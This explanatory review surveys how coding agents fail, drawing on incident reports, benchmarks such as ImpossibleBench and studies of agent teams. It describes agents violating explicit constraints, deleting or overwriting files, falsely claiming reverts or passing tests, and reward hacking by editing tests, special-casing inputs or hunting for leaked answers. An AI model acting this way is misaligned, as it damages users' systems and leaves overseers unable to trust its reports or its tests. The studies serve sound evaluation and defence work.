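In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Code to extend a live system on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers. The developer wrote, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer complained, the agent said it had reverted the file, but the change was still there. The agent had also added a software library without checking whether it would run on Cloudflare. The library crashed the production system and forced an emergency rollback. The developer lost several hours. The incident involved a constraint violation, a false completion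 report and damage to a live system.

In the Azure case, the agent broke no instruction. A developer asked Claude Code to set up infrastructure on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated several other services. It didn't warn the developer about the cost, and everything appeared to work. The developer discovered the mistake six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

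More than 65% of the incidents arose in fixing bugs or in setup and configuration. Of the bug-fixing failures, 65.1% were rated high or critical, as were 68.4% of those in setup. Requests to write documentation led to 46 incidents, more than half of them rated medium or lower. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of catastrophe "scales directly with environmental autonomy", meaning the agent's power to change things. This is surely partly right, since an agent that can't write to a system can't delete its data, but their counts don't establish it. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how likely failure is for each kind of task, because they don't know how often people give agents such tasks without incident.

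The researchers attribute 244 incidents to a failure to prioritise instructions, and 122 to shortcuts that make an error disappear without fixing it. Their analysis of causes relies partly on the agents' own confessions, a weakness also seen in the PocketOS case. In one issue, the agent first invented a Git history to explain a crash and later wrote that it had "tried to blame the user". The researchers also examined 15 incidents to see which part of the agent was at fault, and assigned nine to the model and six to the harness, a result they treat as preliminary.

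### Why the complaints look so much worse

Filing a public issue takes much longer than objecting in a chat, and few people would do it over a misunderstanding about pagination. Someone who lost weeks of work may well want the vendor to know. Al Hasan and Biswas then discarded bugs that had no operational impact, so their sample was selected for harm twice.

The two sets of figures allow a rough estimate of how strong this selection would have to be. Of the 547 failures in the complaints, 326 were rated high or critical and 221 were not, a ratio of about 1.5. Of the episodes from sessions, 11 involved hard-to-reverse damage and 16,107 did not, a ratio of about 0.0007. If both studies had applied the same scale to the same pool of failures, a severe failure would have been around 2,000 times as likely as a milder one to end up among the complaints. The factor falls to about 16 if every episode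 with any damage to a system counts as severe.

The lower factor is plausible. The higher one is probably due largely to differences between the two scales. Al Hasan and Biswas use "high" for severe failures that people can still repair with extensive manual work. Tang and colleagues ask mainly whether the damage was easy to undo. A failure that required an emergency rollback of a production system could rate as severe on the first scale and as easy to undo on the second.

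The session logs probably also understate serious harm. They come from early adopters who publish their chats, and they underrepresent private projects and work inside companies, where many production databases are. SpecStory keeps its logs in the project folder, so an agent that wiped the folder could delete the record of the incident too. Logs also miss harm that appears after the session ends. In the Azure case, the log would have shown no complaint from the developer because the bill came six months later.

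Sampling also explains why the issue counts and the objection rate seem to conflict over time. In the issue data, the number of category labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, then fluctuated between 99 and 182 a month for the rest of the year. The rate of objections per message fell over much of the same period. The number of labels can rise while the objection rate falls when many more people are using agents. However, complaints about forgotten context fell from 22 in September to 7 in December.

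### Harm per session, and failures nobody noticed

Neither study can estimate how often coding agent sessions cause serious harm across all users. A collection of complaints contains no harmless sessions for comparison, and neither do the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues assembled. Session logs do include harmless sessions, but they come from an unrepresentative group of developers.

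This gap matters because coding agents are so widely used. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026 that covered 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions. If 11 in every 20,574 of those sessions caused hard-to-reverse damage, the sample would contain about 7,000 cases. That rate comes from different users and a different product, so it can't be used to estimate the damage in Copilot sessions. The calculation only shows that an event can be very rare for any one developer and still happen thousands of times a month.

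Both studies miss failures that nobody noticed, and there may be many of them. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call a failure invisible when the output was wrong or inadequate and the user didn't react. The user may even thank the AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) applies this idea to AI chats in general, comparing users by how skilfully they work with AI. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the highly fluent. The fluent users had more recorded failures, partly because they pushed back more.

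If developers behave similarly, the number of objections depends partly on how closely they watch the agent. A falling rate could then mean better agents, less attentive developers, or both. Developers have plausibly become less attentive. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than 50% in recent months. But Baumann and colleagues found that developers objected about as often in those sessions as in others, which suggests they haven't simply stopped checking the agent's work.

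False completion reports are especially easy to miss, because someone has to check the work to discover them. Estimates of their frequency vary widely. Tang and colleagues found about 18 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting per 100 sessions, while an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues, found overselling of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. One session can contain several episodes, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, so the two teams must have used very different criteria. Automatic checks don't depend on an attentive user. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of about 7,400 cases, detects actions outside an agent's proper bounds whether or not a developer objects, but only in the tasks its designers chose.

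## Changes that pass their tests and are still wrong

A developer who doesn't read every line an agent writes has to rely on tests. A passing run is good evidence only if the tests check the right behaviour and the agent ran all of them and left them intact. Even then, the maintainers who decide what enters the project's codebase may have good reason to refuse the change.

Take an online shop that gives 10% off any order over $40. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, uses this rule to illustrate a typical agent mistake, which is to discount each item over $40 and ignore the order's total. In Python, the mistake could look like this:

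```python
def total(prices):
    return sum(p * 0.9 if p > 40 else p for p in prices)
```

One item at $50 correctly costs $45. Two items at $30 and $20 should also cost $45, but this code charges $50. Suppose the project has a test for each case:

```python
def test_one_item():
    assert total([50]) == 45

def test_two_items():
    assert total([30, 20]) == 45
```

The wrong code passes `test_one_item` and fails `test_two_items`.

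### Running only some of the tests

If the agent runs only `test_one_item` and then says that all tests pass, it makes a false completion report, even though it did run a test. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 61 of 150 sessions (40.7%).

Each session ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on one of 50 real bugs in Django and Sphinx, two open-source Python projects. The bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports and feature requests that uses hidden tests to decide whether a solution counts. One group of 50 sessions used plain Claude Code. Two other groups worked on the same 50 bugs, each with a different list of common agent failures in the context. GPT-5 then read the record of each session and labelled the failures. The label behind the 40.7% applies when the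 agent ran only some of the tests and reported their success as if all the tests had passed.

The hidden tests accepted the fix in 36 of the 61 sessions with the label, so the figure is not the share of fixes that were wrong. Fixes failed in 41% of the sessions with the label and 29% of the others, which makes a misreported partial run a fairly weak warning sign. Running part of a suite can be sensible, since Django's is large and each session had a limit of 30 minutes. The fault is in the report, because the developer can't tell from it that other tests never ran.

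Describing the failure to the agent didn't prevent it. One of the two lists included this exact pattern, but the failure still appeared in 23 of the 50 sessions with that list, compared with 21 of the 50 without a list. The agent claimed an edit or a passing test without having taken the corresponding action in only one of the 150 sessions.

A complete test run can also go out of date. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who edits the relevant code during the task in a way that conflicts with the goal. Across nine models, the edits lowered the share of solved tasks by 7.7 percentage points on average. The user's conflicting code was still there at the end of 63.3% of the failed runs. Some agents replaced it but didn't test the affected behaviour again.

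### Tests that miss the mistake

Now suppose `test_two_items` doesn't exist. The agent can run the whole suite, report truthfully that everything passes, and still submit code that overcharges customers. Asking the agent to write more tests may not help, because if it has misunderstood the rule, its tests are likely to repeat the mistake.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures this gap by having agents build whole programs against one set of tests and then running a second set the agents haven't seen. When building an SQL database, agents often wrote separate code for each query feature, such as joining tables or grouping rows. Each piece passed its own test, but queries that combined the features failed. The most extreme program in the study memorised answers in a lookup table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate-looking exploits were rare and failures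 to combine features were much more common, so most of the gap seems to come from incomplete work that the visible tests were too weak to expose.

DAPLab found a similar problem when its researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit, in tests that ran until November 2025. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns:

- layouts that don't match the request
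- mishandled application state, such as the order of items in a list
- wrong business rules, as in the discount example
- database errors
- broken calls to outside services
- security holes
- duplicated code
- poor awareness of the rest of the codebase
- suppressed errors

The lab doesn't say how often each one occurs, so the list doesn't show which is most common. The lab's main point is that the application tends to run despite these bugs, so the user sees nothing wrong until much later.

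### Altered tests and hidden errors

An agent that does run `test_two_items` will see it fail. It should then correct the function, but it could instead change the expected value in the test from 45 to 50, or add a line to the function that returns 45 when the prices are exactly 30 and 20. Either change makes the suite pass, but the shop still overcharges.

Hiding an error has a similar effect. In one of DAPLab's applications, a journal, the agent was supposed to connect a button to an AI service that summarises an entry. It used a made-up access key, so every call failed. Instead of a summary, the application displayed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day…". A test that checks only whether some summary appears would pass.

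A model is reward hacking when it earns a good grade by exploiting flaws in the grading. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by taking tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the task description, so that no honest solution can pass. In one version, a single test requires a wrong value, as if `test_two_items` required 46. In the other, two copies of a test require different results for the same input. The instructions told the agents to put the description first, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to modify tests. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions, and the paper calls the share of passes the cheating rate.

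When one value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which involve large codebases, but on only 2.9% of tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are short and self-contained. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their code recognised the test's input, some counted calls in order to return different outputs for the same input, and some returned an object that compared as equal to any value.

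Several simple measures lowered these rates, though none worked everywhere. On the self-contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench equivalents they only cut it from 66% to 54%, but an option to stop and flag the task for a human brought it down to 9%. That option reduced cheating far less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. With read-only tests they solved as many as before, but they could still cheat by writing code that recognised a test's input.

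The 76% can't be taken as GPT-5's cheating rate on real work, where an honest solution usually exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports much lower rates on tasks that agents can solve honestly, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the instructions warned against it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's published test results. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

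Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested frontier models on problems they had not seen, in an environment that contained no copy of the answer. Nearly every model still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems. The models looked for the official fix in the project's history, then in Git's internal storage, then in the rest of the file system. Gui argues that models learn this habit during training, in environments where such searches do find the answer.

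### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether one agent's cheating affects the others. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. It could submit correct code that failed the test or report the test as faulty, but the instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test.

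When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% broke this rule. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams broke the rule. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence, found only in the team instructions, telling agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

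Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop the copying. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may work as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same code more often when it had that label. Permission alone does not easily explain why agents copied rejected cheats, but the record also shows them a method, because it contains working code that passes a test no correct solution can pass.

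A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating, but its effect depended on when it came. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

In a larger experiment, Vaid connected agents in 12 networks of 256 and planted one agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

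It is less clear whether the habit carries over to other tasks. In one experiment, agents received a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

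Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. So the results show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but not how often it starts in real teams of agents.

### Working code that a maintainer would refuse

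Finally, suppose the agent gets the rule right:

```python
def total(prices):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return subtotal * 0.9 if subtotal > 40 else subtotal
```

Both tests pass, and customers pay the right price. But suppose the project already has a discount function, which the invoices use. If the shop later raises the discount to 15% and a programmer changes only that function, the basket and the invoice will show different prices. A maintainer who knows the codebase would ask the agent to use the existing function.

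METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates how often this kind of disagreement occurs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers, who did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

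Reviewers refused some changes over style and project conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem, errors the tests had missed. METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor could revise the code after the first review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Rejections on GitHub have more varied causes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents and found that projects had merged 71% of them. Codex, which wrote most of the sample, had a merge rate of 83%, compared with 51% for the other four agents combined. Documentation changes had the highest merge rate, at 84%, while the rate was 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

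The researchers then sampled 600 rejected pull requests and read the 562 that were still accessible. In 228 cases, nobody had meaningfully reviewed the change before it was closed. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests, and 99 failed the project's automated builds or tests. Reviewers called the code incorrect or incomplete in only 34 cases. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that an agent's code was wrong, and the 228 unreviewed changes could include both good and bad code.

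### Why the benchmarks changed

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of coding agents. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark).

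The most common error here was rejecting correct work. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one. The models' training data also included some of the answers. When OpenAI checked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized answers, each reproduced the official fix for at least one task.

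OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers identified the main flaw as tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

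FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Hidden tests check behaviour, a language model assesses code quality, and automatic limits catch changes to unrelated files. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there, as `test_one_item` would with the faulty discount, can't detect the bug.

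One task requires a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the right text, but if someone later redirects the function's output, only the first line of the warning will go to the new destination. The maintainer had listed this as a reason to reject a change, so the change failed.

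Scores from June 2026 show how much harder this benchmark was for the same models. The last column gives scores on Diamond, the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks. Most of the figures come from Lu and colleagues and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
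| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

Stricter grading alone can't explain the gap between the columns, because the tasks are different and Cognition chose the hardest ones for Diamond. Cognition also sells its own coding agent, Devin. In October 2026 it released FrontierCode 2.0, which again grades whether a maintainer would merge the change.

### Whether better tests and newer models close the gap

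These failures may be temporary. Many of the measurements come from 2025 models, and the tests were often poor. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems its maintainers found.

The data partly support this. The best Diamond score more than doubled when Fable 5 appeared. Claude Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 on impossible problems, and in Vaid's experiments Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. But gpt-5.6-luna, another 2026 model, cheated in nearly every such case, and Gui found models searching for leaked answers as late as November. Progress on cheating seems to depend heavily on the developer and the task.

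The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers may be widening. In METR's data, the share of changes that maintainers would merge grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. The trend is weak, though, because it loses statistical significance when METR includes only the models that were the best available at their release, and it reverses for one of the three projects.

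When `test_two_items` is missing, better tests would catch the discount error. They can't help if the agent runs only half of them or rewrites the ones that fail. Preventing that requires someone other than the agent to keep the tests and run them, as is done with the hidden tests in these benchmarks.

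## Fixed pipelines in place of agents: Agentless

In a fixed pipeline, an ordinary program keeps and runs the tests and decides every other step. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether repairing software requires an agent, and built a system of the same name that doesn't use one. Agentless takes a bug report and a codebase and returns a patch, a set of proposed edits. The program sends the model a series of prompts, and the model can't call tools or change the order of the prompts. In systems that divide planning, editing and verifying among several agents, by contrast, each agent still chooses its own steps.

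### One bug, stage by stage

Suppose a customer of the online shop reports being charged $50 for two items priced at $30 and $20, although orders over $40 should get 10% off. The codebase has several hundred files, and the faulty `total` function is in `pricing.py`.

Agentless first gives the model the bug report and a list of the project's folder and file names. The model picks the files most likely to need a change. File names can mislead, so Agentless also searches the files' contents. An embedding model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Agentless looks for the code whose list is closest to the bug report's. It then combines the model's picks with the search results and keeps three files, here `pricing.py`, `basket.py` and `invoices.py`.

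Next, the model receives a skeleton of the three files, which lists their classes and functions without their code. It picks `total`, receives that function's full code, and selects the lines to edit. Agentless runs this line selection four times, with some randomness, and keeps the four results separate.

For each answer, the model sees the chosen lines with ten more on either side and writes ten patches, which makes 40 in all. A patch consists of some existing code to search for and the code to replace it with:

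```
search:   return sum(p * 0.9 if p > 40 else p for p in prices)
replace:  subtotal = sum(prices)
          return subtotal * 0.9 if subtotal > 40 else subtotal
```

The model also writes 40 versions of a reproduction test, a short program that shows whether the reported bug is present. For the shop, it could be:

```python
result = total([30, 20])
print("Issue resolved" if result == 45 else "Issue reproduced")
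```

Agentless runs every version on the unrepaired code and discards those that don't print "Issue reproduced". It keeps the most common of the rest.

To choose a patch, Agentless first runs the project's existing tests on the unrepaired code and notes which ones pass. The model can exclude tests whose results a correct fix would change. Agentless runs the remaining tests against all 40 patches and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then keeps only those that make the reproduction test print "Issue resolved", or ignores that test if none do. Finally, it strips out differences in spacing and comments and chooses the patch that occurs most often.

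The vote can make up for weak tests. A patch that takes 10% off every order, however small, would pass both `test_one_item` and the reproduction test above. If three of the 40 patches do this and 25 calculate the subtotal correctly, the correct version wins. But if most of the patches get the rule wrong in the same way, the vote selects a wrong patch.

With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, at an average cost of $0.70 per bug. The open-source agent SWE-agent fixed 55 with the same model, at $2.53 per bug. No open-source system scored higher than Agentless at the time, although the best commercial one reached 43%. OpenAI then used Agentless to demonstrate how well GPT-4o and its successor o1 could code. These scores are now dated, but they showed that much of what agents achieved in 2024 was possible without letting the model choose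 its steps.

### Failures it removes and failures it keeps

The model in Agentless has no shell tool, so it can't look for an access token and send a deletion request, as the PocketOS agent did. It also can't search the codebase aimlessly or loop endlessly, because the program requests a fixed number of outputs, roughly 90 per bug with the default settings. False completion reports aren't a problem either, because Agentless runs the tests itself and uses the results directly instead of relying on the model's account of them.

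Agentless also makes it harder for the model to cheat on tests. The model writes its patch without seeing the reproduction test, and hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating in ImpossibleBench. The protection is incomplete because a bug report often contains the same example as the test.

Agentless still needs an isolated environment. It runs up to 40 model-written reproduction tests per bug, and a bad one could delete files just as a shell command could.

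The most common failure is looking in the wrong place. Xia and colleagues measured how often the remaining code still included every location that the project's own developers had changed:

| After narrowing to | Average lines of code left | Bugs with all the right locations included |
|---|---|---|
| three files | 3,424 | 81.7% |
| classes and functions | 698 | 58.3% |
| lines to edit (each of four answers) | 165 to 213 | 48% to 50% |

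Some bugs can be fixed in more than one place, so these figures slightly overstate the problem. But if the right file is not among the first three, no later stage can add it.

The tests are also weak. Agentless produced a reproduction test for 213 of the 300 bugs, but only 94 of these tests passed when run on the developers' own fix. Xia and colleagues attribute this partly to bug reports that omit necessary details. The tests still helped. Choosing patches by vote alone solved 77 bugs, adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96. For another 30 bugs, at least one of the 40 patches was correct, but Agentless chose an incorrect one.

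### Pipelines and agents with the same model

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, points out that a benchmark score reflects the model, the harness and many small settings together. Comparisons that keep the model fixed are therefore much more informative than leaderboards.

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three systems that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The agent OpenHands solved 53.0%, Agentless 50.8%, and a simpler agent from Anthropic 49.0%. The gap between OpenHands and Agentless is 11 problems, too few to show that either design is better. Agentless also solved 30 problems that neither agent solved.

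In a sample of 150 problems that at least one system had failed to solve, 51.3% of Agentless's failures involved looking in the wrong place. About half of each agent's failures involved errors in testing and revising, such as misreading a test result or repeating an edit that hadn't worked. Agentless can't make these errors because it has no revision stage, but this also means it can't use a failed test to improve its fix.

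Of the problems where the developers' fix changed several files, OpenHands solved 25.3%, Agentless 18.3% and Anthropic's agent 11.3%. An agent's freedom to explore evidently doesn't guarantee good results on larger changes. However, only six of the 497 patches Agentless generated changed more than one file.

A more recent comparison favours the pipeline over general-purpose agents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VulnResolver*, used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to repair 80 security flaws in C and C++ programs:

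| System | Flaws repaired | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a general agent | 20.0% | $0.05 |
| SWE-agent, a general agent | 37.5% | $0.11 |
| Pipeline modelled on Agentless | 48.8% | $0.03 |
| PatchAgent, an agent for security flaws | 57.5% | $0.10 |
| The same pipeline with two agents added | 75.0% | $0.07 |

The conditions suited a pipeline. The benchmark supplies a program that triggers each flaw, so the pipeline did not have to write its own reproduction test, and the average correct repair changed 11 lines in 1.1 files. The researchers also designed their pipeline for this kind of flaw but ran the general agents with the benchmark's existing scripts. PatchAgent, which is also specialised, beat the plain pipeline. The result is good evidence that a cheap pipeline can handle small, well-defined repairs, but weak evidence about anything larger.

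Neither comparison used a model from 2026. A November 2026 experiment in *SkillBridge* suggests that imposed structure matters less, though it did not involve a pipeline like Agentless. *SkillBridge* repairs agent skills (packaged instructions and scripts for agents) when they fail on a different operating system. When the agent worked directly on the same 175 cases without the structured review steps, it still achieved much of the improvement, and the structured version did only slightly better.

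### Tasks that need discovery and revision

The best argument for agents is that a programmer often can't know the necessary steps in advance. Suppose `total` is correct, but the checkout page calls it once for each item instead of once for the whole order. Given the same bug report as before, Agentless would probably select `pricing.py` again and write 40 patches for a function that already works. An agent could run `total([30, 20])`, get the correct $45, and then look at the code that calls `total`.

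In the 2024 results, the best commercial agents already did better than Agentless when a bug report gave no clue to the bug's location, and Xia and colleagues credit the agents' search tools. Finding the right code was the largest activity for 26 of 28 agents in *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in large software systems.

Zhang and colleagues measured more directly how much discovery helps by adding two agents to their pipeline. One explores the codebase and reports what it finds. The other inserts conditions that should always hold, such as an index staying within its list, and runs the program to see which fail. The pipeline receives both agents' reports and otherwise works as before. The exploring agent alone raised the share of repaired flaws from 48.8% to 61.3%, and the two together raised it to 75.0%.

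The reports helped little in finding the faulty code. The pipeline repaired 52.5% of the flaws when it used the reports only for that, and 70.0% when it used them only for writing the patch. Exploration seems to have helped mainly by explaining the flaw, so an agent may be worth its cost even when the flaw's location is obvious.

### Kimi-Dev: from pipeline to agent

Agentless uses an existing model without further training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for a pipeline and then turned it into an agent in *Kimi-Dev*. They regard the two designs as successive stages of training, because it is much easier to train a model on the separate tasks in a pipeline. Each task has a short answer that a program can check, whereas an agent may take a hundred steps before a test shows whether it succeeded, and it is hard to tell which steps contributed to the result.

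Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has two roles. As BugFixer, it finds the faulty file and edits it. As TestWriter, it finds the right test file and adds a test that should fail before the repair and pass afterwards. The team started with the open model Qwen 2.5 and trained it on about 150 billion tokens (pieces of text), mostly from GitHub bug reports and code changes. They then added worked examples with long written reasoning. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generated edits and received a reward of 1 if the tests confirmed its answer and 0 otherwise.

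When it works as a pipeline, Kimi-Dev writes 40 patches and 40 sets of tests and runs each patch against all the valid tests. Every patch gets a score:

score = (failing tests that now pass ÷ all failing tests) + (passing tests that still pass ÷ all passing tests)

If 60 tests failed and 200 passed before the repair, a patch that fixes 54 and preserves 190 scores 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85 out of 2. The pipeline selects the patch with the highest score. It solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result for any pipeline at the time.

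The team made an agent by training the model further on 5,016 trajectories recorded from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent solved 48.6% in a single attempt. The pipeline's 60.4% is 12 points higher, but it depends on choosing from 40 patches. With one patch and one set of tests, the pipeline solved 48.0%, almost the same as the agent.

The agent had more to gain from repeated attempts. At least one of its ten attempts was correct on 74.0% of the problems, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. These figures are upper limits, because in practice something has to pick out the correct attempt.

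The pipeline training did reduce the amount of agent training needed. After about 100 agent trajectories, Kimi-Dev matched the best single-attempt result that the original Qwen model achieved with all 5,016. Yang and colleagues also checked how the agent would have done if it had submitted its first complete repair without testing it. Over three runs of the benchmark, 605 of these early repairs were correct, compared with 718 of the final ones. Revision helped substantially, although the later steps also included writing new tests.

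By then, agents with stronger models had overtaken the best pipeline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified as an agent, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, solved 72.7%. Much of that progress came from the models, and nobody in these studies ran Claude Sonnet 4 in a pipeline for comparison. But developers increasingly train models to use tools in a loop, which probably gives agents a growing advantage on difficult tasks.

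### Structured workflows in companies

Outside coding, fixed sequences of steps remain common. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed AI agents and surveyed people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. In the survey, 68% of the deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. The developers said they limited the agents' freedom to keep them reliable.

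These workflows are less rigid than Agentless. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but it chooses its own actions within each task.

The figures are also weak evidence about coding. The survey covered 26 fields, with finance, technology and corporate services among the largest, and the 68% comes from only 60 answers. Pan and colleagues identify two of the 20 cases as coding agents, and one is the only case in the study with unrestricted exploration. It works in a sandbox, and its changes must pass strict automated checks before they reach the live system. Compilers and tests can check code within minutes, while an insurer may take months to learn that a decision was wrong. It is therefore more reasonable to let a coding agent choose its own steps, provided the checks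 are good.

Companies that use coding agents tend to restrict what happens to the agents' output. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) reviews agents that work in the automated systems for building, testing and releasing software. Such an agent may choose its own steps to diagnose a failed build and write a repair, but a person has to approve the pull request that contains the repair. No agent in the publicly documented systems they examined could change the approval rules or the release process without human consent.

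## A filesystem that holds changes for review: YoloFS

YoloFS is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores files and handles programs' reads and writes. It keeps an agent's changes to any file on the user's machine separate from the real files until the user accepts them, just as a pull request keeps an agent's code out of the shared codebase until a person approves it. Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

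### What the 290 reports describe

The reports appeared between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the others come from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

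In 158 reports, an agent caused actual harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. The figures on harm cover only the first two groups, 207 reports in total.

Agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of the 207 reports, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. One user kept documents in iCloud, Apple's online storage, which had left empty placeholders on the disk. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets. Confining agents to the project folder would prevent much of this, but they often have good reason to leave it. For example, programs keep their settings in the user's home folder, and package managers install software in shared folders.

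Of the 152 reports that show how the agent reacted, 68% describe it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call these false accounts lies, although a public report can't show whether the agent intended to deceive.

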